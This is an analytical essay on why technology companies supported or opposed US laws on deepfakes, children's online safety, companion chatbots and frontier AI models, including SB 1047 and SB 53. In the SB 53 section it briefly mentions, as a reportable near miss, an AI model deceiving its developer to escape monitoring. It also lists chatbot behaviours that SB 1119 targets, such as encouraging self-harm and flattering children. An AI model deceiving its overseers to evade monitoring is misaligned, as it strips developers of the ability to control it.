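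X endorsed the bill when its passage was nearly settled. The Senate had again passed it unanimously in February 2025, the president and first lady had backed it publicly, and a House committee had approved it on April 8. MLex's *X and Adobe join effort to pass Take It Down Act* (2025) dates X's support to April 10, less than three weeks before the House vote. X's chief executive attended the signing and posted that she was "honored", according to the White House's *ICYMI* (2025). Roblox (2025) announced that its founder also attended.

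The early endorsements are better evidence of what the companies wanted, since Microsoft, TikTok and Meta could have waited in July 2024 to see whether the bill would advance. But endorsing it carried little risk, because the bill had sponsors from both parties, the committee approved it unanimously, and few companies would want to defend publishing fake nude pictures of schoolgirls.

Strategic accommodation doesn't easily explain these endorsements, because it requires a stricter alternative that the companies wanted to avoid. The committee described Cruz's bill as the only AI legislation in Congress with a 48-hour removal rule, so the early endorsers weren't choosing a milder version of it. They may have hoped to replace differing state laws with one national rule, as TikTok's letter suggests. But according to the National Law Review, the Act doesn't preempt similar state takedown laws,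 and the companies supported it anyway.

### What the law would cost

Several of the endorsers already had most of the systems they would need to comply. Meta had supported the development of StopNCII.org, a service that lets people create a digital fingerprint, or "hash", of an intimate image without the image leaving their device. Participating platforms compare the hash with the pictures their users upload and remove any matches. In its letter, TikTok cited its use of the service as a reason for supporting the bill. Snap was more explicit, writing on the day the House committee voted that the law would "codify and strengthen industry standards" (Snap's *Enhancing the Safety of our Community* (2025)).

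A platform can ban these images and still be slow to remove them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* quotes a letter, led by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and signed by X, which said that "social media companies refuse to remove sexually explicit intimate images". For a company with good tools but slow staff, the Act's deadline and threat of penalties were new. The FTC's chairman also told platforms to give each removal request an identifying number, which the Act doesn't mention, according to the law firm Wiley's *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*.

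Microsoft's changes give an idea of the extra work. The company announced a clearer reporting form in *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery*, published in the month the platform duties began. It had been piloting StopNCII matching in Bing since September 2024, and now extended it to OneDrive, Xbox and the free version of Teams. This matching goes further than the Act's rule on known identical copies, so Microsoft can't have done all of this just to comply.

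The Congressional Budget Office's *Commerce and Consumer Regulatory Legislation* (2025) estimated that the law would cost the FTC $4 million over 2025–2030 but gave no figure for platforms. As a made-up example, suppose a large platform receives 200,000 requests a year, and each takes a reviewer ten minutes at $30 an hour. The reviews would cost $1 million a year, which we assume the platform was already spending. If meeting the deadline takes a quarter more staff time, the law adds $250,000 a year, or $1.25 per request.

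Suppose a small forum gets 20 requests a year. Reviewing them takes less than four hours, but somebody has to check for new ones every day, even at weekends, because a request that arrives on Friday evening is due by Sunday evening. Half an hour of checking a day at the same wage costs $5,475 a year, or about $274 per request. The forum may also need a lawyer. In its *Reminder*, the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, advises any site with user uploads to assume that the law covers it and to consult one.

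The Act's penalties also burden small platforms more than large ones. They can reach $53,088 per violation, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. If the FTC treated ten missed requests as ten violations, the total could be $530,880. That would bankrupt many small sites, while a company with $100 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than three minutes.

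There is little sign that large companies backed the Act to build a moat against smaller rivals, although its coverage fits that motive. The Act exempts e-mail and broadband providers but not small platforms, and it even covers nonprofits. But small forums pose little threat to Meta. Internet Works, a coalition of online companies, supported the bill and said an amendment had made compliance easier for small and medium-sized firms. A company that wanted to burden smaller rivals should have resisted that amendment, but no endorser did so in its published statements.

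### Speech and encryption

The main objection to the Act is that its removal rules are too broad. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, critics think people may ask platforms to remove lawful content, and that the user who posted it has no way to challenge a good-faith removal. Platforms risk a penalty for leaving up an unlawful picture but are immune if they remove a lawful one, so a cautious platform will remove anything doubtful. These mistakes mostly harm users rather than the platform, so we can't infer from a platform's support for the law whether the objection is right.

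*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, calls the law "a sweeping speech-removal regime with few safeguards" and the industry's support for it "shortsighted". Some opponents of online abuse who supported the criminal half of the law are also alarmed about takedowns, according to *Take it down act notice removal social media deepfake*, an article on the site techyes. Critics also fear selective enforcement, and the article quotes Trump's 2025 remark to Congress: "I'm going to use that bill for myself".

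The sponsors replied that the bill was "narrowly tailored" and followed the Supreme Court's case law on free speech, partly because it covers a fake only if a reasonable person would find it realistic (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Unanimously Passes Cruz-Klobuchar Bill Stopping AI ‘Revenge Porn’*). This is a good defence of the criminal half, since the highest courts of six states have upheld comparable criminal laws. But it doesn't answer the objection to the removal duty, which is triggered by a person's request rather than a court's finding. The Act sets no penalty for making a false request.

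The encryption objection comes from the definition of a covered platform. The Act exempts e-mail but counts "messages" as user content, and the FTC lists messaging services among the covered platforms. On a service with end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the provider can't find an image to remove it. Critics fear that such services will have to weaken their encryption or scan pictures on users' phones.

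The duty applies only to images published on the platform, so how serious this is depends on what "published" means. Congress didn't define the word, according to the Congressional Research Service. Sending a picture to one person may not count as publishing it, but at least one federal court has taken a broader view of direct messages under another section of the same communications law. When the sponsors announced that the bill had passed the Senate, they defended it against concerns about speech but didn't mention encryption. An explicit exemption for encrypted messages would have settled the matter.

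### The right to sue and bans on tools

The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue anyone who knowingly makes or shares such an image without consent, solicits and receives one, or keeps one intending to share it. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks politicians' positions on the bill, lists fixed damages of $150,000, or $250,000 in cases linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims would have ten years to sue.

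The Senate passed the bill in 2024, but it stalled in the House. The Senate passed it again in January 2026 after a backlash over deepfakes made with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, according to Axios' *Grok deepfakes accelerate Hill action* (2026). In November it was stuck in the House again, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026).

Far fewer technology companies have backed the DEFIANCE Act than the Take It Down Act. OpenAI endorsed the DEFIANCE Act on June 24, 2026 (MLex, *OpenAI endorses US Defiance Act targeting nonconsensual deepfakes*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement Of DEFIANCE Act* also lists Microsoft, Mozilla and Bumble as endorsers. It does not list Meta, Google, Amazon, X, Snap, TikTok or Roblox, all of which supported the Take It Down Act.

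The DEFIANCE Act mostly doesn't threaten platforms, so the companies' absence from its supporters is not strong evidence against them. Axios' *Why DEFIANCE Act could pass Congress* (2024) cited the bill leaving Section 230 alone as a reason to expect it to pass. Supporting it would probably burden a social media company less than supporting the Take It Down Act. The missing companies may dislike private lawsuits on principle, or may not have bothered to endorse the bill. A better test would be whether they support a bill that lets victims sue a platform for ignoring a valid removal request.

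Digital-rights campaigners don't have the same objections to the DEFIANCE Act that they have to the takedown rules. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* argues that the bill's narrow wording protects online speech from censorship. Companies that wanted to help victims without risking over-removal could therefore have endorsed it, but of the eight in the table, only Microsoft is on its list of endorsers.

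Neither law imposes a duty on the companies whose AI tools make the images. In a joint letter to the House in April 2025, Meta, Google, Amazon, X and several associations blamed "bad actors" who misuse AI. After the House vote, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised the law as "a balanced precedent for AI regulation" in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Advancement of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). A precedent for punishing users and leaving the tools unregulated suits AI developers.

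The EU has gone further and banned AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban began to apply in December 2026. In May 2026, Microsoft wrote that it "welcomes" the EU's work against these apps. Microsoft was supporting the aim, not endorsing a particular text, and the ban requires little of Microsoft as long as its own image tools refuse such requests. We also can't infer from one company's statement how the other endorsers would respond to a rule aimed at their own AI products.

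## Why do technology companies split over child-safety laws?

Child-safety laws divide the large platforms because legislators can choose which company has to do the work. A child who opens Instagram on an iPhone is using Apple's device, Apple's app store and Meta's app, and a law could require an age check at any of the three. The platforms ended up on the same side of the Take It Down Act, which gave them all the same duty.

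The simplest explanation for the split is that a company supports laws that put the work and legal risk on someone else and opposes laws that put them on itself. This burden-shifting resembles moat-building, except that the company left with the burden needn't be a competitor.

### Age checks in the app store

App stores in Utah, Texas and Louisiana must check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. The store then tells the app which age group the user belongs to. The federal App Store Accountability Act would extend this approach nationwide. Apple and Google run the app stores on almost all American phones, so they would do most of the checking. A store can't tell who is a minor without checking everyone, so it would also have to collect evidence of age from adults, keep it secure and answer for mistakes.

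Meta, Snap and X backed the state laws, and none of them runs a major app store. Without such a law, each company has to work out for itself which of its users are children, and is blamed when it guesses wrong. If the store supplies the age, an app that acts on it can blame the store when the age turns out to be false. The apps do lose one defense, since a company that has been told a user is 12 can't claim it didn't know.

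There is also a good public argument for this arrangement. Suppose 100 million people each use ten apps that need to know their age, and each check costs 50 cents (these numbers are made up). If every app does its own checks, the total is $500 million. If the app store checks each person once and shares the result with the apps, the total is $50 million, and parents deal with one form instead of ten. Apple and Google would pay nearly all of that $50 million, so Meta can sincerely argue that the arrangement is efficient while also saving money from it.

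Apple's main public objection is about privacy, because an app store would have to collect sensitive information even from people who only want a weather app. The concern is real, and it is also one you would expect from the company that would have to collect the information. An age check in the app store also misses children who reach a service through a web browser.

Under California's AB 1043, the operating system sends apps a user's age bracket, the apps have to act on it, and nobody has to show identification. Parents can enter a child's age when they set up the device, and apps must treat the bracket as the main indicator of the user's age, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill that relies on this signal.

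Google and Meta both backed AB 1043, although it imposes duties on each of them. Burden-shifting explains Google's support less easily than Meta's, because Android has to collect users' ages. But asking for an age is much cheaper than verifying one, and three states had already chosen verification, so Google's support looks more like strategic accommodation. Google also owns YouTube, which benefits from receiving the age signal, as any other app does.

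### The Kids Online Safety Act

The duty of care in the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) goes further than age checks, because it leaves each company to work out how to prevent harms such as compulsive use. A regulator can later argue that the company did too little. The cost depends heavily on the product. Instagram makes more money when people scroll for longer, so serious measures against compulsive use could reduce Meta's revenue. Apple mostly sells devices, so it would have little to change.

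Apple backed KOSA and Meta fought it, but their positions were reversed on app-store checks, so each company supported the bill that would mainly bind the other. Meta reportedly offered to drop its opposition to KOSA in exchange for immunity from state-law claims, which suggests that it was worried about lawsuits at least as much as about redesigning its apps.

OpenAI endorsed KOSA in the spring of 2026, according to its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. The article describes KOSA as a bill about social media platforms, so the bill probably put little burden on OpenAI. Endorsing it may also have helped OpenAI politically, because Lehane expected Republican states to emphasise children's safety in their AI laws, and KOSA's Republican sponsor, Senator Marsha Blackburn, was then the favourite to become governor of Tennessee.

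Snap is the clearest case that burden-shifting doesn't explain. Snapchat is a social platform with many teenage users, and KOSA would put the same duty of care on it as on Instagram. Snap endorsed the bill anyway, as did X and Pinterest. Snap may have been moat-building, expecting the duty to hurt Meta more than itself. It may have wanted to distance itself from Meta's reputation, or its managers may have thought the bill was right. The endorsement alone doesn't show which motive Snap had, but if it wanted to burden Meta, it should object to replacing the duty of care with the House's milder "reasonable policies" standard.

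### Companion chatbots in California

Companies can less easily shift the burden of chatbot laws onto others because the company that makes a chatbot often runs the app too. California defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. According to the committee's analysis, this definition can include ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, as well as apps such as Replika that offer friendship or romance. About half of teenagers report using companion chatbots, and 11% use them daily.

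On October 13, 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 243, which requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users in danger to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI and suggest a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Early versions of the bill also required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement after companies objected, according to the trade association TechNet.

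Hours later Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of having sexually explicit conversations (Newsday, 2025). The Senate had already narrowed the bill to "the most egregiously harmful behaviors" (California Legislature, *AB 1064*, 2025), but Newsom said that it might still lead to "a total ban" on minors using these products.

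He had a point. If a chatbot has a million conversations with teenagers every day and goes badly wrong in one of them, its maker can foresee that this will happen again, however careful the company is. The law would therefore arguably stop the company from offering the chatbot to teenagers at all. If the law required "reasonable measures" instead, the company might be able to comply, but it would also have more room to argue in court that its failures were unavoidable.

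In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, which sponsored AB 1064, blamed the bill's veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign." KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists, along with major industry groups, actively opposed a bill that Common Sense Media had co-sponsored, apparently AB 1064.

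Both organisations then proposed competing ballot measures, which let California's voters pass a law directly. On January 9, 2026, they merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the measure would require age assurance (establishing a user's age), give parents control over their children's use of AI, and ban advertising aimed at children. It would also stop chatbots from manipulating children through emotional dependency or simulated romance. The group's chief executive called the compromise "the strongest youth AI safety measure in the nation’s history", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026).

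Other child-safety groups opposed the measure. In March 2026 a coalition published an open letter entitled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". The advocacy group Children Now complained of "numerous loopholes" and serious limits on enforcement. OpenAI and Common Sense Media put the measure on hold, but legislators used its framework as the starting point for SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill. So OpenAI helped shape the bill it later endorsed in a letter of support.

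### What SB 1119 requires and how it changed

The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, names the law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. Most of the law's duties begin on July 1, 2027. Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. If it admits minors, it must also, by default, limit them to one hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent can change those limits. It must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from behavior such as encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest in a child or claiming to be conscious.

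Some of the work still goes to other companies. Operators have to get users' ages from the AB 1043 signal where they can, so Apple and Google collect the ages through their operating systems. Instead of getting ages, an operator may give every user most of the protections meant for children.

Companies that don't admit minors are exempt from most of the law, but they must still establish users' ages and describe publicly how they do it. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that Anthropic, which bars users under 18, negotiated an exemption. OpenAI told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" in the negotiations.

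On July 1, 2026, the committee listed no AI developer for or against the bill. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and other associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. The table compares the June 25 version with the one Newsom signed.

| Provision | June 25 version | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year, with full reports to the attorney general | First by 2029, then normally every two years; the attorney general gets a summary and can request the full report for cause |
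| Smaller companies | No general exemption from audits | Exempt from audits until 2032 if annual revenue is below $500 million |
| Lawsuits by families | Over any violation that caused actual harm; punitive damages possible | Only over specified duties; no express right to punitive damages; emotional harm must be serious |
| Warning parents | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm, if the accounts are linked | As soon as practicable after an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, or a direct link to a crisis line instead |
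| Memory of past chats | Deleted within 48 hours unless a parent consents | Off by default, but operators can enable it for 16- and 17-year-olds if they add safeguards |
| Advertising in chats | Prohibited | Labelled, age-appropriate advertising allowed if it relates to the current session |
| Push notifications | Off during certain hours | Off by default at all times |

The law became stricter in places. Besides the change to notifications, legislators replaced a general ban on "excessively sycophantic" answers with a list of specific behaviours, such as disproportionate flattery and encouraging a child to hide chatbot use. The industry coalition had asked for such a list because it found "sycophantic" too subjective. Legislators also softened or dropped the audits, annual risk assessments and punitive damages, all of which the coalition had opposed. They kept the time limits, which TechNet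 had opposed.

Under the signed text, an operator whose chatbot detects a threat of self-harm can connect the child to a crisis line instead of alerting a parent. The operator must try to notify a parent if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes a stronger rule, under which operators must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

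The final amendments came on Friday, August 28, and OpenAI's letter of support is dated the same day. The company announced its endorsement on Monday, August 31, shortly before the bill passed. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reports that Friday's changes narrowed the situations in which families could sue, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tried to speak to Newsom the week before. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly that week, and nobody has shown that Altman caused the changes. The bill passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Newsom signed it on September 10.

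OpenAI's statement gives some idea of what it valued. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, lists the provisions that the company strongly supports, including age checks, independent audits and limits on targeted advertising, but not families' right to sue. She also praises policymakers for trying to preserve "responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory feature". The bill had moved towards the company's position on that subject.

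The signed law is closer than the June version to the policy agenda OpenAI had already published that month, so the amendments don't prove that its support was insincere. In the agenda, OpenAI called for youth risk assessments, age assurance, parental controls and independent audits. It also wanted companies to notify parents "when appropriate" and governments to be able to check compliance, but it didn't mention private lawsuits.

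OpenAI had also already built some of what the law requires. On August 18, ten days before its letter, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, with automatic protections for users aged 13 to 17. The letter mentions features such as quiet hours and break reminders but no two-hour daily limit, so the law probably requires OpenAI to do more than it was doing, even before the audits begin.

### How far burden-shifting goes

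The next table sorts the endorsements by whether the endorsing company would have to do a substantial part of what the law mainly requires. It leaves out Microsoft, which backed KOSA and would have some duties under it through services such as Xbox.

| Measure | Who does most of the work | Backers that mostly avoid it | Backers that share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| App-store age checks | App stores | Meta, Snap, X | None |
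| AB 1043 | Operating systems ask for ages; apps act on them | None | Google, Meta |
| KOSA | Social media platforms | Apple, OpenAI | Snap, X, Pinterest |
| SB 1119 | Chatbot operators | None | OpenAI |

Six of these eleven endorsements come from companies that would do some of the work themselves. Apple and Google resisted the app-store laws, Meta fought KOSA, and OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the stricter chatbot bill. All four companies would have carried the burden of the measures they opposed. Burden-shifting therefore predicts opposition better than support, though the sample is small and a company can fight a bill quietly through a trade association.

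Lawsuits and public anger help explain why a company might accept a duty it can't pass on. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The following month, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into several AI companies, and California's attorney general told OpenAI he had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT and children (Fortune, 2025). In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies demanding safeguards, including independent audits. In 2026, a father sued Google over its chatbot's alleged role in his son's suicide (Axios, *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*, 2026), and bereaved parents urged senators to pass strict rules (Axios, *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots*, 2026).

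After lawsuits, OpenAI introduced parental controls and the chatbot company Character.AI barred minors altogether. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* suggests that companies may have taken such steps to ward off federal regulation. Whatever the motive, a company that has already built the controls would spend less to comply with a law requiring them.

Families could also sue without SB 1119. In May 2025 a Florida judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence in a case over a 14-year-old's death and let it proceed as a product-liability claim. The parties later settled. A new right to sue adds less risk if courts already accept such claims. SB 1119 also doesn't protect OpenAI from other claims, because it leaves companies' duties under other laws in place.

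But the lawsuits can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI was already facing the Raines' suit when AB 1064 reached Newsom's desk, and its industry was still fighting that bill. By the following August, OpenAI could expect some law to pass, because Newsom had committed in his veto message to working on a new bill in 2026. SB 1119 also had the milder "reasonable measures" standard. Lehane described similar reasoning about the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, telling Politico that it was never "a question of whether regulations were going to happen or not", only of what kind. This reasoning closely matches the definition of strategic accommodation, which fits OpenAI's conduct on SB 1119 better than burden-shifting does.

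The evidence that OpenAI changed its mind is weaker. On September 9, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) listed SB 1119 among four California bills that OpenAI was backing. He wrote that the company had reconsidered some of them because of "the recent jump in capabilities". He may have meant the other bills, since that would be an odd reason to support SB 1119's limits on how chatbots flatter teenagers.

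A desire to hold back smaller competitors doesn't explain OpenAI's endorsement of SB 1119 well, because the version it endorsed exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from audits until 2032. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, had complained that audits would cost small companies disproportionately. The exemption leaves children less protected, because it probably covers many of the small apps that sell companionship directly.

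In other states, companies have tried to narrow who is covered. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that they are seeking chatbot rules that would exempt some of their key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes a Hawaii bill whose disclosure rules for minors apply only if a company has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of a user's age, and an Arizona bill that protects only minors who hold an account. Some safety advocates argue that a company could avoid these rules for a child who uses a chatbot without registering, even if it suspects the user is a child. In that case nobody would have the duty, whereas burden-shifting moves it to someone else. SB 1119 makes the rules harder to avoid by requiring operators to establish users' ages or protect everyone.

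## Why did AI developers oppose SB 1047 and accept later state laws?

Google, Meta and OpenAI argued against SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and Anthropic gave it only qualified approval. OpenAI now supports all three later laws on frontier models, in California, New York and Illinois, and Anthropic has backed the ones in California and Illinois. The companies accepted these laws mainly because they demand less than SB 1047 did, but that doesn't explain why both supported the yearly audits in Illinois.

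### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut down every copy under the developer's control, and write a "safety and security protocol", a plan for preventing critical harms. These harms included a biological attack with mass casualties and a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

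The developer had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, so writing a weak plan and following it wouldn't be enough. It also couldn't release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such a harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check every year whether the developer had met these duties. Cloud companies would have to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

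SB 1047 tied its maximum penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train a model. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of that cost for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the limits would be $50 million and $150 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and could ask a court to intervene before any harm occurred.

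### The case against SB 1047

The large developers did not object to safety plans as such. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic pointed out that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had similar plans, and that 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to publish theirs. SB 1047 would have gone further by letting a state official challenge a plan as inadequate and a court make the company pay. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, said that "liability is alien to tech" and that this was what worried the companies.

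The opponents' letters partly support him. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked Newsom to veto the bill because of "untenable liability risks", the checks on cloud customers and the shutdown duties. Google wrote that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Meta objected to having to meet "standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta's objection was reasonable. Anthropic similarly wrote that safety research was so new that the state might well be wrong about which precautions work.

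Meta also objected because it lets people download and modify its Llama models, and SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care over many modified copies as well as the original. This mattered less to rivals that run their models on their own servers, because they can watch for misuse and cut off customers. Meta can't recall a model that people have downloaded 300 million times. The bill would not have required Meta to shut down copies it no longer controlled, but a court could still have considered whether Meta had taken enough care before releasing the model.

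OpenAI opposed SB 1047 on August 21, after legislators had softened it, and didn't ask for further amendments. It argued that frontier models were a federal matter and objected to giving California's attorney general and a new state board responsibility for plans about weapons risks. It suggested that states regulate subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring instead. Senator Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He overstated his case, since OpenAI did criticise state enforcement, but he was right that it found little fault with the duties the bill imposed.

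OpenAI's argument for federal regulation also applies to the state laws it now supports. SB 53, for example, covers biological and nuclear weapons too, and California's attorney general enforces it. Either OpenAI later stopped waiting for Congress, or the federal argument was never its main reason for opposing SB 1047.

### Anthropic's proposed trade

In its July letter, Anthropic proposed to legislators that, until something went wrong, the state should mostly just check that companies published a safety plan, followed it and told the truth about it. In return, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if a poor plan had contributed to it, even if a criminal had misused the model. Anthropic argued that courts wouldn't blame a laptop's manufacturer if a terrorist used the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer can't prevent such misuse, but that an AI developer can train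 its model to refuse.

This was an unusual request for a company to make. It would cost the least for a company that expects its own plan to be good, because it would rarely have to pay.

Anthropic judged that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and what it had asked for. The next table compares some of Anthropic's requests with the bill that passed.

| Anthropic's request | Final version of SB 1047 |
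|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state agency | Abolished, but some of its powers moved to another agency |
| Consider the quality of a company's plan when judging "reasonable care" | Included |
| Drop rules on the pricing of computing power and AI models | Dropped |
| Limit enforcement before any harm occurs | Narrowed, but courts could still issue orders |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | Still 72 hours |
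| Drop the checks on cloud customers | Kept |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Not narrowed as requested |

In his August letter to Newsom, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the remaining burden feasible for companies like his. He particularly liked that the bill would stop developers from misleading the public about their safety tests, which no law then prevented. He wrote that any such law would need to require transparency, but warned that with transparency alone companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk only public disapproval. He therefore said the law should also give companies a reason to make their plans effective, for example through liability.

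### What was left in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on frontier models. According to the California Senate Rules Committee (2025), the experts recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections in a June 2025 report, which Wiener used as the basis for SB 53. One of the group's three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later accepted a senior job at Anthropic. His move came after the report and doesn't show that Anthropic influenced it, although people who suspect regulatory capture look for links like this one.

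The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but, for its main duties, replaces the $100 million training-cost test with a revenue test. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining its approach to ten topics, such as how it recognises dangerous capabilities and protects its models from theft. The company chooses the approach and can change the framework later, as long as it publishes any material change and the reason for it within 30 days.

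Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own framework, misleads the public or fails to report an incident. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties, and a much smaller share for Google. SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general seek damages after a catastrophe, a power SB 53 leaves out.

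SB 53 also defines a reportable incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a frontier model within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 requires a report only once the theft has led to death or injury, when a warning is much less useful. It does cover one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and this makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

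When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it argued that without the bill, developers might feel growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. But the bill lacked most of what Amodei had wanted beyond transparency, because it penalises a company for breaking its safety plan but not for having a weak one. Anthropic also complained that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the previous year's efforts, although Amodei had called the plans in the amended SB 1047 "flexible".

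Anthropic gave qualified approval to a strict bill, SB 1047, and endorsed a milder one after the governor vetoed it. This is almost the reverse of strategic accommodation. A company that wanted some law, and had just learned how strict a law the governor would sign, would do the same. So would a company that was happy to see the stricter provisions disappear, though it would have had less reason to speak up for SB 1047.

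### Did OpenAI oppose SB 53?

Accounts of OpenAI's position on SB 53 differ. Gizmodo reports that the company "ultimately endorsed" the bill, while the blogger Alex Goryachev (2026) writes that it opposed the bill before it passed. OpenAI's letter to Newsom, sent about a month before the final votes, does not show that the company endorsed or opposed the bill at the time.

In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He did not mention SB 53 by name. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had committed to let a federal centre evaluate its models, so if Newsom had agreed, it could have satisfied California's requirements without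 doing anything new.

*The Safe Harbor Trap*, by a critic who writes as nomadsvagabonds, described this as substitution rather than harmonisation. That seems right, at least for the federal route. OpenAI's federal commitment covered testing for capabilities that matter to national security, while SB 53 also requires companies to publish their frameworks and protects whistleblowers. Lehane also asked the state to accept a company's signature without checking whether the company had kept its promises.

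California granted only a small part of the request. SB 53 allows the state to let developers report incidents under federal rules instead of state rules, if the federal rules are at least as strict. Developers can't substitute the EU code, and the law's other duties still apply.

The Senate committee's list of registered positions on SB 53 from September 9, 2025 doesn't include OpenAI among the bill's supporters or opponents. This fits the letter, although the list also omits Anthropic's endorsement from the day before. OpenAI tried to weaken SB 53's effect on itself without formally opposing the bill, accepted the law once it passed, and publicly supported it by June 2026. It had been blunter with the federal government in March 2025, when Lehane complained about "overly burdensome state laws", according to Fortune (2025).

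### New York and "reverse federalism"

After New York's RAISE Act lost its audit clause, it closely resembled SB 53. Politico reports that it, too, avoids new liability and very large penalties. The Springfield Business Journal says New York still requires a single audit when a company first becomes large enough to be covered. This conflicts with the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' account, so the newspaper may be describing an earlier version of the bill.

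Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI safety group that co-sponsored SB 53, told Politico that OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken both California bills, and had then weakened New York's by pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to match California. Calvin is not a neutral source, since OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53.

But Lehane told Politico that OpenAI's lobbyists had been particularly successful in shaping both laws through the governors, who worried that strict rules would drive away business. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had engineered his decisions. Calvin is probably right about which way OpenAI was pushing, but it's harder to say how much difference its lobbying made. Trade associations were also lobbying for weaker laws, and Newsom's experts had recommended transparency rules two months before OpenAI wrote its letter.

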